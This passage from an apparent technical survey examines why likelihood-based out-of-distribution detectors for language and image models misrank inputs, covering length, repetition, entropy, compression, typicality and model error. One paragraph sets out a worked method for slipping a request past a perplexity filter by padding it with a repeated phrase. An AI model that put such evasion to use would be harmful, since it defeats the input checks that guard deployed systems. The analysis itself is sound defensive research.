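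In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) checks for this by matching lengths. He groups test inputs into bands by token count, draws equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs from each band that contains both, and computes AUROC on this sample. He repeats the draw with several random seeds and averages the results. One score based on a model's internal representations fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on a collection of spam text messages, which is barely better than guessing. Another rose from 0.528 to 0.805, so length had been hiding a useful signal. These scores don't use likelihood, but the same method can be applied to scores that do. Zhang and colleagues report 0.960 for raw likelihood on the same spam collection without matching lengths, and some of that figure may come from length too.

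Matching by length changes which texts the test covers. In Saghir's main analysis of the spam messages, matching kept only 30% of the usable inputs, and the result applies only to lengths that both groups share. Matching also balances length bands rather than exact lengths, so small differences can remain within a band.

A quicker check is to use the number of tokens as the score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) included this baseline when comparing scores for spotting wrong answers. Length alone was competitive with purpose-built scores when correctness was measured by word overlap with a reference answer, but it came last when another language model judged correctness, which agreed better with human judges. For an OOD benchmark, a length-only AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction is a reason to ask for matched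 results.

For pairs like the newsgroup posts and the image captions, the lengths may overlap too little for matching to work. Cutting all the texts to the same number of tokens, as Janga and Zhan did, avoids this problem but tests the detector only on the openings of long texts, where the model has the least context.

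## Why likelihood favours simple and repetitive inputs

A language model can assign higher probability to OOD text than to ID text even after the detector divides the log-likelihood by length. Perplexity is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it, whatever the text's length.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports some extreme cases. The ID data came from MNLI, a collection of premise-hypothesis pairs in ten genres of English, and the detector used the perplexity of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on those pairs. The OOD data were seven challenge sets, which researchers build to expose particular weaknesses in language-inference systems. One is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built from sentence templates for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). The other six come from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), which describes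 how to construct such tests automatically.

| OOD set | How its pairs are built | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | Fill in templates so that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise | 0.983 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 0.445 |
| Spelling Error | Misspell one word of the premise | 0.439 |
| Word Overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 0.424 |
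| Numerical Reasoning | Test reasoning about quantities, with many of the same words in both parts | 0.275 |
| Length Mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 0.196 |
| Antonym | Copy the premise and replace a word with its opposite | 0.045 |

An Antonym pair might be "the room was cold" and "the room was hot". Antonym pairs had lower perplexity than ordinary MNLI pairs in more than 95% of comparisons, and a threshold that caught 95% of the Antonym pairs would also have flagged nearly every ordinary pair. Yet a simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both easily told them apart, scoring 0.973 on Antonym and 1.000 on Length Mismatch.

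The scores for Negation, Spelling Error and Word Overlap, all between 0.4 and 0.5, are harder to interpret. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* attributes the Negation and Word Overlap scores to changes too small to detect, but a misspelling should raise perplexity a little, which would put Spelling Error slightly above 0.5. The stress-test pairs may therefore differ from the ID test pairs in some other way, such as formatting. That difference could explain all three scores, but it is unlikely to explain scores as low as 0.275, 0.196 and 0.045.

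### Repetition

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* attributes these three reversals to repetition. Length Mismatch repeats a phrase, and in the other two sets the hypothesis repeats much of the premise. The experiments didn't vary the number of repeats directly, but two of the sets come close to doing so: the phrase "and true is true" gave an AUROC of 0.424 when it appeared once and 0.196 when it appeared five times. (The comparison isn't clean, because the single phrase was in the hypothesis and the five copies were in the premise.)

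Copying lowers perplexity, as some invented figures show. Suppose a premise has ten tokens at 4 nats each. With an ordinary hypothesis of ten tokens at 3 nats each, the pair averages 3.5 nats, a perplexity of 33. In an Antonym pair, nine tokens of the hypothesis might be at only 0.3 nats each because they repeat the premise, while the changed word is at 6. The average falls to 2.4 nats and the perplexity to 11. Scoring only the hypothesis, with the premise as context, would widen the gap, with the ordinary hypothesis averaging 3 nats and the Antonym one 0.87.

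In their study of text generation, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that a phrase becomes more probable under a language model each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length, and even for random ones. When they used GPT-2 Large to search for a highly probable continuation of a story about unicorns, the output soon became the name of a Mexican university repeated over and over. Language models generally give well-formed text high probability, but the most probable long texts are often generic and repetitive.

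Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition affects token probabilities in a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and gave the model each one followed by 100 copies of it. They then compared each token's probability in the copies with its probability in the original. In the first copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than in the original, even for the random strings. The probabilities rose with further copies before levelling off, and they rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with.

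People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row; Xu and colleagues found a rate of 0.02% in their Wikipedia data. But names and phrases often recur. A message that mentions Ameena once is likely to mention her again, so a good language model has to raise the probability of words it has already processed. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetitive loops in the output. When they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training, the loops became much rarer. Newer models still produce such loops, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies small models that transcribe documents, argues that the method used to generate text isn't their only cause.

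An attacker can get an OOD request past a perplexity detector by padding it with a repeated phrase. For example, a request of 20 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 5.5 nats per token would be rejected at a threshold of 4.5 nats. If the attacker adds a four-token phrase five times, and its tokens average 5 nats the first time, 1 nat the second time and 0.1 nats after that, the average over all 40 tokens falls to 3.4 nats and the detector accepts the request. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because almost any phrase works.

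Xu and colleagues propose a training method that might help. They fine-tune the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalise it unless each token's probability falls from one copy to the next. Their model produced fewer repetitive loops, and its perplexity on ordinary text was no worse. A detector built on such a model should assign lower likelihood to repeated phrases, but the researchers tested the method on text generation, not on OOD detection.

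### Entropy and divergence

Repetition is one case of a more general effect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain it by splitting the average score of a source into two parts. Let q(x) be the probability that a source produces the text x, and p(x) the probability that the model gives it. For any text that the source can produce,

−log p(x) = −log q(x) + log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

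Averaging both sides over texts from the source gives

E[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term, H(q), is the source's entropy, the average negative log-probability of its own output. It is low for predictable sources and doesn't depend on the model at all. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the source. A detector needs only the second term, but its score contains both. OOD text therefore scores lower than ID text on average whenever

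H(q_OOD) + KL(q_OOD ‖ p) < H(q_ID) + KL(q_ID ‖ p)

Training reduces KL(q_ID ‖ p) towards zero but does not change H(q_ID). If the ID text is varied and the OOD text is predictable, the difference in entropy can be larger than the difference in divergence.

A language with nine words makes this concrete. Say the ID source produces "a" half the time and each of eight other words one time in sixteen, independently of what came before. The model matches it perfectly. In bits, "a" costs 1 and every other word costs 4, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 bits per token. Here is how that source compares with three OOD sources:

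| Source | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID source | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Only "a" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The eight other words, equally often | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only one of the eight other words | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The source that produces only "a" and the source that uses all eight other words both diverge from the model by 1 bit. The first has a perplexity of 2, against about 5.7 for real ID text, so it looks more normal than ID text and a detector would accept it. The second has high entropy, which raises its perplexity above the ID average, so the detector would flag it.

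The last row shows that the detector can still flag text from a low-entropy source. The source always produces the same word, but the model gives that word a probability of only 1/16. Something similar probably explains the high AUROC on HANS. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template, with sentences such as "The senator near the lawyer danced", so anyone who knew the templates could predict the pairs well. A model fine-tuned on MNLI hasn't learned those templates and has little basis for predicting which occupation comes next. The hypotheses use only words from the premise, but often in a different order, which makes them harder to predict by copying. Repeated phrases, however, follow a pattern that the model has already learned from ordinary text.

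A difference in averages doesn't guarantee that individual texts will be in the wrong order. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a condition under which most of them are. Let μ be the amount by which the average ID score exceeds the average OOD score, and σ² the sum of the two variances. If μ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality implies that a random OOD text scores lower than a random ID text with probability at least

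1 − σ² / μ²

For texts of T tokens in the nine-word language, with "a" as the only OOD word, μ is 1.5T and σ² is 2.25T, so the bound is 1 − 1/T. At ten tokens, the order is therefore wrong at least 90% of the time. The exact figure is 99.9%, and the AUROC is 0.0005. The wrong order becomes more likely as texts get longer, although longer texts usually make a detector more reliable.

The decomposition is an identity, and it holds for text as well as images. But it doesn't show how much of a particular failure comes from entropy, because the entropy of real data is hard to estimate, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left that measurement to future work. They also note that a perfect model would give zero probability to anything the ID source can't produce, which makes the divergence infinite. Real MNLI premises presumably never end with "and true is true" five times, so a perfect model of MNLI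 would reject the Length Mismatch pairs. GPT-2 accepts them partly because it models MNLI imperfectly and generally tends to predict repeats. But people who write contradictions for MNLI could easily produce some of the Antonym pairs, so even a perfect model might give those a high probability.

A similar sum affects detectors that use distances instead of likelihoods. Saghir used features of a model's internal representations to measure how far texts lie from the centre of the ID data. A group's average squared distance from that point is the squared distance of the group's centre plus the group's spread around its centre. Hateful tweets had a more distant centre than ordinary ones but clustered more tightly, and the AUROC was 0.444 even after length matching. When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545. On spam messages, which were more spread out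 than normal ones, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Removing the effect of spread helps when the OOD data are less varied than the ID data, but can hurt when they are more varied.

### The same failure in images

Much of the research on this effect has used images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow computes exact likelihoods by reversibly transforming images into simple noise. The researchers then scored new CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers in the same format. They measured bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the negative log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits lower for the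 average SVHN image than for the average CIFAR-10 image.

When Nalisnick and colleagues trained the model on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers. The decomposition predicts this if CIFAR-10 has the higher entropy, because the entropy and divergence terms then both lower its expected likelihood. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the most probable images were blocks of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other kinds of model also gave house numbers higher likelihoods, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and stopping the training earlier wouldn't have either.

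Nalisnick and colleagues offered an explanation based on pixel values. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but less variance, so they lie inside the range the model has learned. As this explanation predicts, reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood. The explanation has no direct counterpart for text, because tokens are not quantities and have no mean or variance.

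Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that the preference for simplicity also appears within a single dataset. Different kinds of model ranked CIFAR-10 test images in similar orders, from smooth and plain to busy and detailed. They then trained new models on only the image with the lowest likelihood under the original model. For a transformer that predicts pixels, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the original. The preference therefore can't come only from simple examples in the training data. Lu and colleagues extend the claim to language models, where they expect repetitive or nearly meaningless strings to have high likelihood, but their measures of complexity (compressed JPEG size and differences between neighbouring pixels) apply only to images.

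### Subtracting the compressed size

If likelihood favours simple inputs, a detector could measure how simple each input is and correct for it. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measures simplicity by the size of the input after lossless compression. A compressor stores predictable data in fewer bits, so simple images make smaller files.

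They first checked that complexity drives likelihood. They averaged larger and larger blocks of pixels in images of random noise until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for detecting house numbers, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

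Their corrected score, for which higher values mean more likely OOD, is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits. (They divide both terms by the number of pixel values.) A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an input implicitly gives it a probability p₀(x) = 2^(−L(x)), so the score is also a likelihood ratio:

S(x) = log₂ [ p₀(x) / p(x) ]

An ideal compressor would need H(q) bits on average for data from a source q, so the entropy would cancel and the average of S would be KL(q ‖ p). In the nine-word language, the ID source would then score 0, the source that produces only "a" and the source with eight words would each score 1, and the remaining OOD source would score 4. All three OOD sources would therefore score above the ID source. However, the gap for the source with eight words would shrink from 1.5 bits to 1, because its high entropy would no longer raise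 its score.

Real compressors fall short of the ideal, and the results on images were mixed. These are AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with a compressor called FLIF:

| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
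| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction fixed every reversal, but it helped much less with photographs that resemble the ID data, and it made one result worse. The ID scores also came from the models' training images, which makes the detector look better than it is. Held-out CIFAR-10 images, which should score 0.5 against the training images, scored 0.618 with Glow and S.

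The choice of compressor matters too. With Glow, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.787 using PNG and 0.974 using JPEG2000. When Glow was trained on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits were the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.493 using JPEG2000 and 0.997 using FLIF. A developer without OOD examples could not have known which compressor to choose, although Serrà and colleagues found that better compressors tended to give slightly better results.

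Lu and colleagues argue that a correction of this type can improve OOD detection without removing the preference for simple images. Their version uses JPEG size, and its ranking of images still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity. This result needs checking because they define JPEG complexity as the negative of the compressed size, and adding this value to the log-likelihood would strengthen the preference instead of cancelling it.

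Other recent fixes for images change what the model scores. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, computed likelihoods for the outputs of a pretrained image encoder instead of for pixels, and matched the best existing methods. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each image before scoring it, with stronger distortion for images less similar to stored ID examples. The correct ranking returned even when the model received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the comparison with stored examples.

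### Compressors for text

Serrà and colleagues tested their score only on images and mentioned text in just one sentence, about the availability of other compressors. The principle also applies to text, because arithmetic coding can turn any language model into a lossless compressor that needs about −log₂ p(x) bits for a text x. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) used language models as compressors and compared them with gzip, a general-purpose compressor. For text, S is therefore the difference between two compressed file sizes, one from the language model and one from gzip.

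Researchers already use compressed size to measure the complexity of text. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) found that program code compresses better than natural language. The closest existing score is probably the zlib score, which divides the model's loss by the compressed size of the text. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes it as a way to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Because the score divides instead of subtracting, it isn't a likelihood ratio, and the entropy doesn't cancel in the same way.

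A compressor should help with repetition, because gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. Suppose an ordinary premise-hypothesis pair has 30 tokens and takes 151 bits under the language model and 750 under gzip. Adding a phrase five times brings it to 50 tokens, 187 bits and 855 bits. S, the language-model bits minus the gzip bits, rises from −20 to −13 per token, so the padded pair looks more OOD, as it should. But the total S falls from −599 to −668, which makes it look less OOD. Serrà and colleagues did not have this problem because they resized all their images to the same dimensions. For text, the correction for complexity has to be combined with a correction for length.

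A compressor such as gzip works less well on short texts because it starts with no information about English and needs enough text to find patterns. It would usually make a seven-word request longer, and the length of its output would mostly reflect the number of characters. Gzip also detects only literal repetition. A language model can easily predict a sentence such as "I don't know what you want me to do" because the words and their order are common, but gzip can barely compress it. A background model, a second language model whose likelihood the detector divides out, can account for that kind of predictability as well.

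## Typical sets and the limits of a perfect density model

Even a language model that matched the ID source perfectly could rank OOD text as more in-distribution than ID text. In the nine-word language, the model makes no errors but still assigns lower perplexity to a text that only repeats "a" than to real ID text. Researchers disagree about how many of the reversals seen in practice are of this kind and how many come from errors that a better model would avoid. The answer matters to a developer choosing between finding a better model and changing the score.

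### The typical set

The most probable 20-token text in the nine-word language is "a" repeated 20 times, with a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Any particular text with ten "a"s and ten other words has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, which is a billion times smaller. But there are about 200 trillion such texts, and together they make up 18% of the source's output. Anyone who knew the source would expect about ten "a"s in a text and would be very surprised to see twenty.

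Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the same thing happens with images. OOD images can have high likelihood and still lie outside the typical set, where nearly all of a source's output falls. For a text of T tokens from a source with an entropy of H per token, the text is typical if

| −log p(x) / T − H | ≤ ε

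where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, its average surprise (negative log-probability per token) must be close to the source's entropy. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, a typical text in the nine-word language averages between 2 and 3 bits per token. About 88% of the source's 20-token texts meet this condition, and so do more than 99.999% of its 200-token texts. A text of only "a" never does, however long it is.

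Continuous data behave similarly. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from it. Nalisnick and colleagues had previously found that a model of clothing pictures gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, although the model never generated one.

### Flagging text that is too predictable

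The remedy they propose is a two-sided test, which flags inputs with unusually low surprise as well as unusually high surprise. The OOD score is the distance from the entropy:

S(x) = | −log p(x) / T − H |

The entropy of the real source is unknown, so the test estimates it with the average surprise of the training data. To set the threshold, the test repeatedly draws random samples from held-out in-distribution data, computes the distance for each one and takes the 99th percentile of those distances.

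A text of 20 "a" tokens averages 1 bit per token, 1.5 bits below the mean. The surprise of a single token has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, so the average over 20 tokens has a standard error of 1.5/√20, or 0.34 bits. This puts the text about 4.5 standard errors below the mean. A test that flags averages of 1.75 bits or less, or 3.25 bits or more, would catch it and would wrongly flag 4% of ID texts.

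The second threshold has a cost, because the detector now has to spend some of its false alarms on predictable text. Suppose the average surprise of ID texts and of OOD texts follows two normal curves with the same spread. If perplexity has an AUROC of A, the two-sided score then has an AUROC of

A² + (1 − A)²

On that assumption, the two-sided score would help where perplexity's ranking is strongly reversed and hurt where perplexity already works moderately well. It would raise the AUROC from 0.045 to 0.91 on the Antonym pairs from the previous section and from 0.196 to 0.68 on the Length Mismatch pairs, but it would lower an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.63.

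The test can also flag very ordinary inputs. With the invented probabilities from the first section, "set an alarm" averages 1.1 nats per token. If the typical request averaged 3 nats per token and the spread were narrow, the test would flag "set an alarm" even though it is one of the most common requests.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary, because other sets of the same size hold even more probability. The typical set is usually justified as a small set that holds nearly all the probability, which makes anything outside it suspicious, but the same reasoning would justify those other sets. In the nine-word language, for example, one could remove a single text with ten "a"s from the typical set and add the text of only "a". The new set would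 be the same size and slightly more probable, and the removed text would be OOD instead of the added one.

The objection is sound, but the test can still be useful. Flagging predictable text assumes that OOD sources will be repetitive or simple. A developer can have good reasons for that assumption, but the typical-set argument isn't one of them.

### Results by batch size

Nalisnick and colleagues tested batches of images, averaging the surprise over the whole batch before computing the distance. These are the shares of OOD batches that the test caught with Glow, the image model from the previous section:

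| Training images | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

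The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches. It also handled the best-known reversal, in which a model of CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but it needed batches of ten images to detect the house numbers reliably. Averaging over M inputs divides the random variation by √M, so even a small difference in mean surprise can be detected in a large batch.

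An assistant has to judge each request as it arrives. It could pool the requests in one user's session, but a single OOD request among 25 would barely change the average. A long text is easier to judge because its tokens can serve as the batch.

Larger batches don't help when ID and OOD inputs have the same average surprise. With PixelCNN, the test flagged only 1% of the NotMNIST batches at all three sizes, because the likelihoods of clothing and letters overlapped almost completely. With Glow, the test caught only about 20% of batches of 150 when CIFAR-10 was ID and CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, was OOD. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were closer to the training average than those of new faces, so no threshold could have worked.

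A similar failure occurs in the nine-word language. A text that alternates "a" with one other word averages exactly 2.5 bits per token, which equals the entropy, so it looks more typical than most ID texts. For 20-token texts of this kind, the two-sided score has an AUROC of 0.09, so the test introduces a new reversed ranking even though it removed an earlier one.

### Why language fits the definition imperfectly

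*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) examines typical sets as a guide to generating text, and the reservations it raises also apply to detection. The theorem that long samples become typical assumes a stationary, ergodic source. In a stationary source, next-token probabilities depend on the preceding tokens and not on the position in the text. In an ergodic source, one sufficiently long sample reveals the statistics of the whole source. A language model with an end-of-text token isn't ergodic, because no other token can follow that one.

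Mixed sources cause a related problem in practice. If the ID data contain both legal contracts and chat messages, a long contract has a likelihood near the average for contracts, and a long chat has one near the average for chats. The overall mean may lie between the two, where hardly any real text falls. A two-sided test centred on that mean would need a wide tolerance to accept both genres, and it would give its best scores to text that resembles neither. The mean also varies with length, so the test needs a separate centre for each length.

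Meister and colleagues also point out that a model's distribution differs from that of human language. If the theorem applies, random samples from a model nearly always fall in the model's own typical set, yet people often find them incoherent. Estimating the centre from real ID text, as Nalisnick and colleagues do, corrects for part of this difference, but it can't correct the model's probabilities for individual texts.

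Meister and colleagues propose a stricter condition, local typicality, which compares each token's surprisal with the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. An improbable word is therefore acceptable where the entropy is high. In human-written stories, summaries and Wikipedia text, the differences between surprisal and entropy cluster around zero. The condition would probably do little to detect repetition. After several copies of a phrase, the model gives the next token a probability close to one, so the entropy and surprisal are both close to zero and the repeated text meets the condition.

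### Re-encoding the data

The arguments about typicality start from a given density. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that for continuous data, the density depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent the data.

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that high values are more common. Somebody else records the same measurement as x² or x⁴. No information is lost, since x can always be recovered. But re-encoding stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, and the density has to change to keep the probabilities the same. For an invertible re-encoding f with slope f′(x), the new density is

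p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

| Recorded as | Density where x = 0.3 | Density where x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x⁴ | 5.6 | 0.6 |

Under the density of x, the lower measurement looks more anomalous. Under the density of x², the two look equally normal, and under the density of x⁴, the higher one looks more anomalous. All three densities are exactly correct, so a better model would not change these rankings.

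Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a positive density on a convex space (one with no gaps or dents), some re-encoding turns the density into almost any positive, continuous score. The two-sided test also fails, because if the re-encoded data are uniform, every point has the same density and is therefore perfectly typical. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution, and hence its entropy, unchanged.

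Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer under every invertible re-encoding, and that detectors based on density alone don't. A ratio of two densities meets this requirement because re-encoding multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels. Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero under re-encoding, so an OOD input that the ID source could never produce remains detectable. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real data have such a clean boundary between possible and impossible inputs, since the slightest random noise in every pixel would make every image possible.

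The argument largely doesn't apply to text. A language model gives each text a probability, which, unlike a density, doesn't depend on the scale of the data's coordinates. Converting every text one-to-one into another character encoding leaves each text's probability unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data and that invertible re-encodings don't change probabilities.

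They add that someone still has to decide which texts count as the same. Converting text to lower case merges "Set an alarm" with "set an alarm" and adds their probabilities. A model with whole-word tokens may merge every unknown name. If people phrase a common request in a thousand ways, its probability is spread over a thousand strings, each of which may be less probable than a rare request with only one natural wording.

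Dividing by the number of tokens brings back a dependence on encoding. Suppose a request full of product names has a log-likelihood of −40 nats and an ordinary one has −36. One tokenizer splits them into 8 and 12 tokens, so their average negative log-likelihoods are 5.0 and 3.0 nats per token, and the product request looks more OOD. A second tokenizer breaks the names into smaller pieces and splits the requests into 16 and 12 tokens. If the total log-likelihoods stay the same, the averages become 2.5 and 3.0, and the ranking reverses. The two-sided test has the same weakness because it uses the same average.

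Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem. It makes scores comparable across tokenizers, although it still favours texts whose characters are easy to predict. (Even the total log-likelihood can depend slightly on the tokenizer, because most vocabularies allow several ways to split a string and detectors usually score only one.)

### Small errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods of house numbers to model error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and detection would be easy.

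A model can make such large mistakes and still almost never generate house numbers, as they show with a small calculation. Suppose the ID source produces a million different inputs with equal probability, and the OOD source produces 10,000 others. The model moves 1% of the probability from the ID inputs to the OOD ones, spread evenly. Each OOD input now has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and each ID input has slightly less, so the OOD inputs rank higher. Yet the model generates an OOD input only 1% of the time, and its average negative log-likelihood on ID data rises by just 0.01 nats, from 13.8155 to 13.8256.

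If there were only 100 OOD inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and the loss would rise by about 0.0001 nats. A model can therefore produce good samples and have a good held-out likelihood but still reverse the ranking. For text, this suggests that a model can overrate a small family of repetitive texts with almost no increase in training loss.

Some experiments with images support the account. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows, a model family that includes Glow, learn correlations between nearby pixels that aren't specific to the training images, so other images with similar correlations can also get high likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ model to assign lower likelihoods to chosen OOD images, and its likelihoods for ID images stayed high. The same kind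 of model can therefore avoid the error, but ordinary training doesn't prevent it, and this method needs examples of the OOD images.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also starts from the difference between typical and high-density inputs, but it offers a rival interpretation. It proposes a new test whose success suggests that the failure of ordinary likelihood tests doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues say instead that tests like this one may work because they compensate for errors in the model. Good detection results are compatible with both interpretations, so they can't settle the dispute.

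The model-error account assumes that the ID source could never produce the OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption untestable for images, and it is less plausible for text. For example, someone could easily ask an alarm-setting assistant what goes well with navy blue. When both sources can produce the same text, no detector can be perfect, however good its model.

### High density in thin regions

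In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why a model can assign high density to images that it almost never generates. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a very dense region can still have negligible probability if it is thin enough. Simple images lie in such regions because they have a lower local intrinsic dimension than complex ones, meaning that there are fewer independent directions in which the data can vary around them.

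Their illustration has two clusters in three-dimensional space. The ID cluster spreads over a distance σ in two directions and has a small thickness η in the third. The OOD cluster spreads over σ in only one direction, and the model gives it a small share δ of the total probability. The centre of the OOD cluster is still denser than the centre of the ID cluster whenever η is smaller than about σδ. For example, if σ is 1 and δ is one in a million, this happens when η is below about one millionth.

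Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its estimated dimension is low. With flows, this raised the AUROC for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model from 0.063 to 0.936, and for digits under a clothing model from 0.073 to 0.951. For celebrity faces under the CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's practical performance, because the evaluation uses the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, which a developer couldn't identify without OOD examples.

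The method preserved detection where likelihood already worked. With house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC stayed at 0.987, whereas the correction for compressed size scored 0.771. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that earlier remedies are too closely fitted to the well-known reversals, because researchers often leave the easy cases out of their comparisons.

Kamkari and colleagues also argue against blaming poor fit. A flow trained on clothing images gave digits higher likelihoods than it gave to clothing images it had generated itself. A model's density is by definition exact for its own output, so error can't explain that ranking. But they agree with Zhang and colleagues that the density around the OOD images should have been close to zero. Both groups describe a model that places nearly all of its probability correctly but is wrong in a tiny region, and they differ mainly over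 whether to call that a poor fit.

The detector works only for flows and diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Tokens can't vary by small amounts, so a language model's probabilities have no intrinsic dimension in this sense. The closest counterpart of volume is the number of texts of a given kind. For example, only one 20-token text consists entirely of "a". That text can be far more probable than any other single text, yet the source can still be unlikely to produce it.

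### The question a density answers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that most current detectors do not measure the probability that an input is OOD, which by Bayes' rule depends on the OOD source as well as the ID source. Classifier-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, and density models measure how probable the input is under the ID source.

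As a result, a better density model can be a worse detector. In one of their examples, ID values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true ID model flags very low values as OOD because they are rare in the ID data, although they are even less likely to be OOD than values near 0. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the ID data badly, but it ranks higher values as more likely to be OOD and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

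Li and colleagues found the same conflict in features an image classifier computes from photographs. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, then gradually made the Gaussians spherical. The model's fit to ID data got worse, and its OOD detection improved at every step. In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source and trained a second Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first. With celebrity faces as OOD data, the imperfect copy had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true model.

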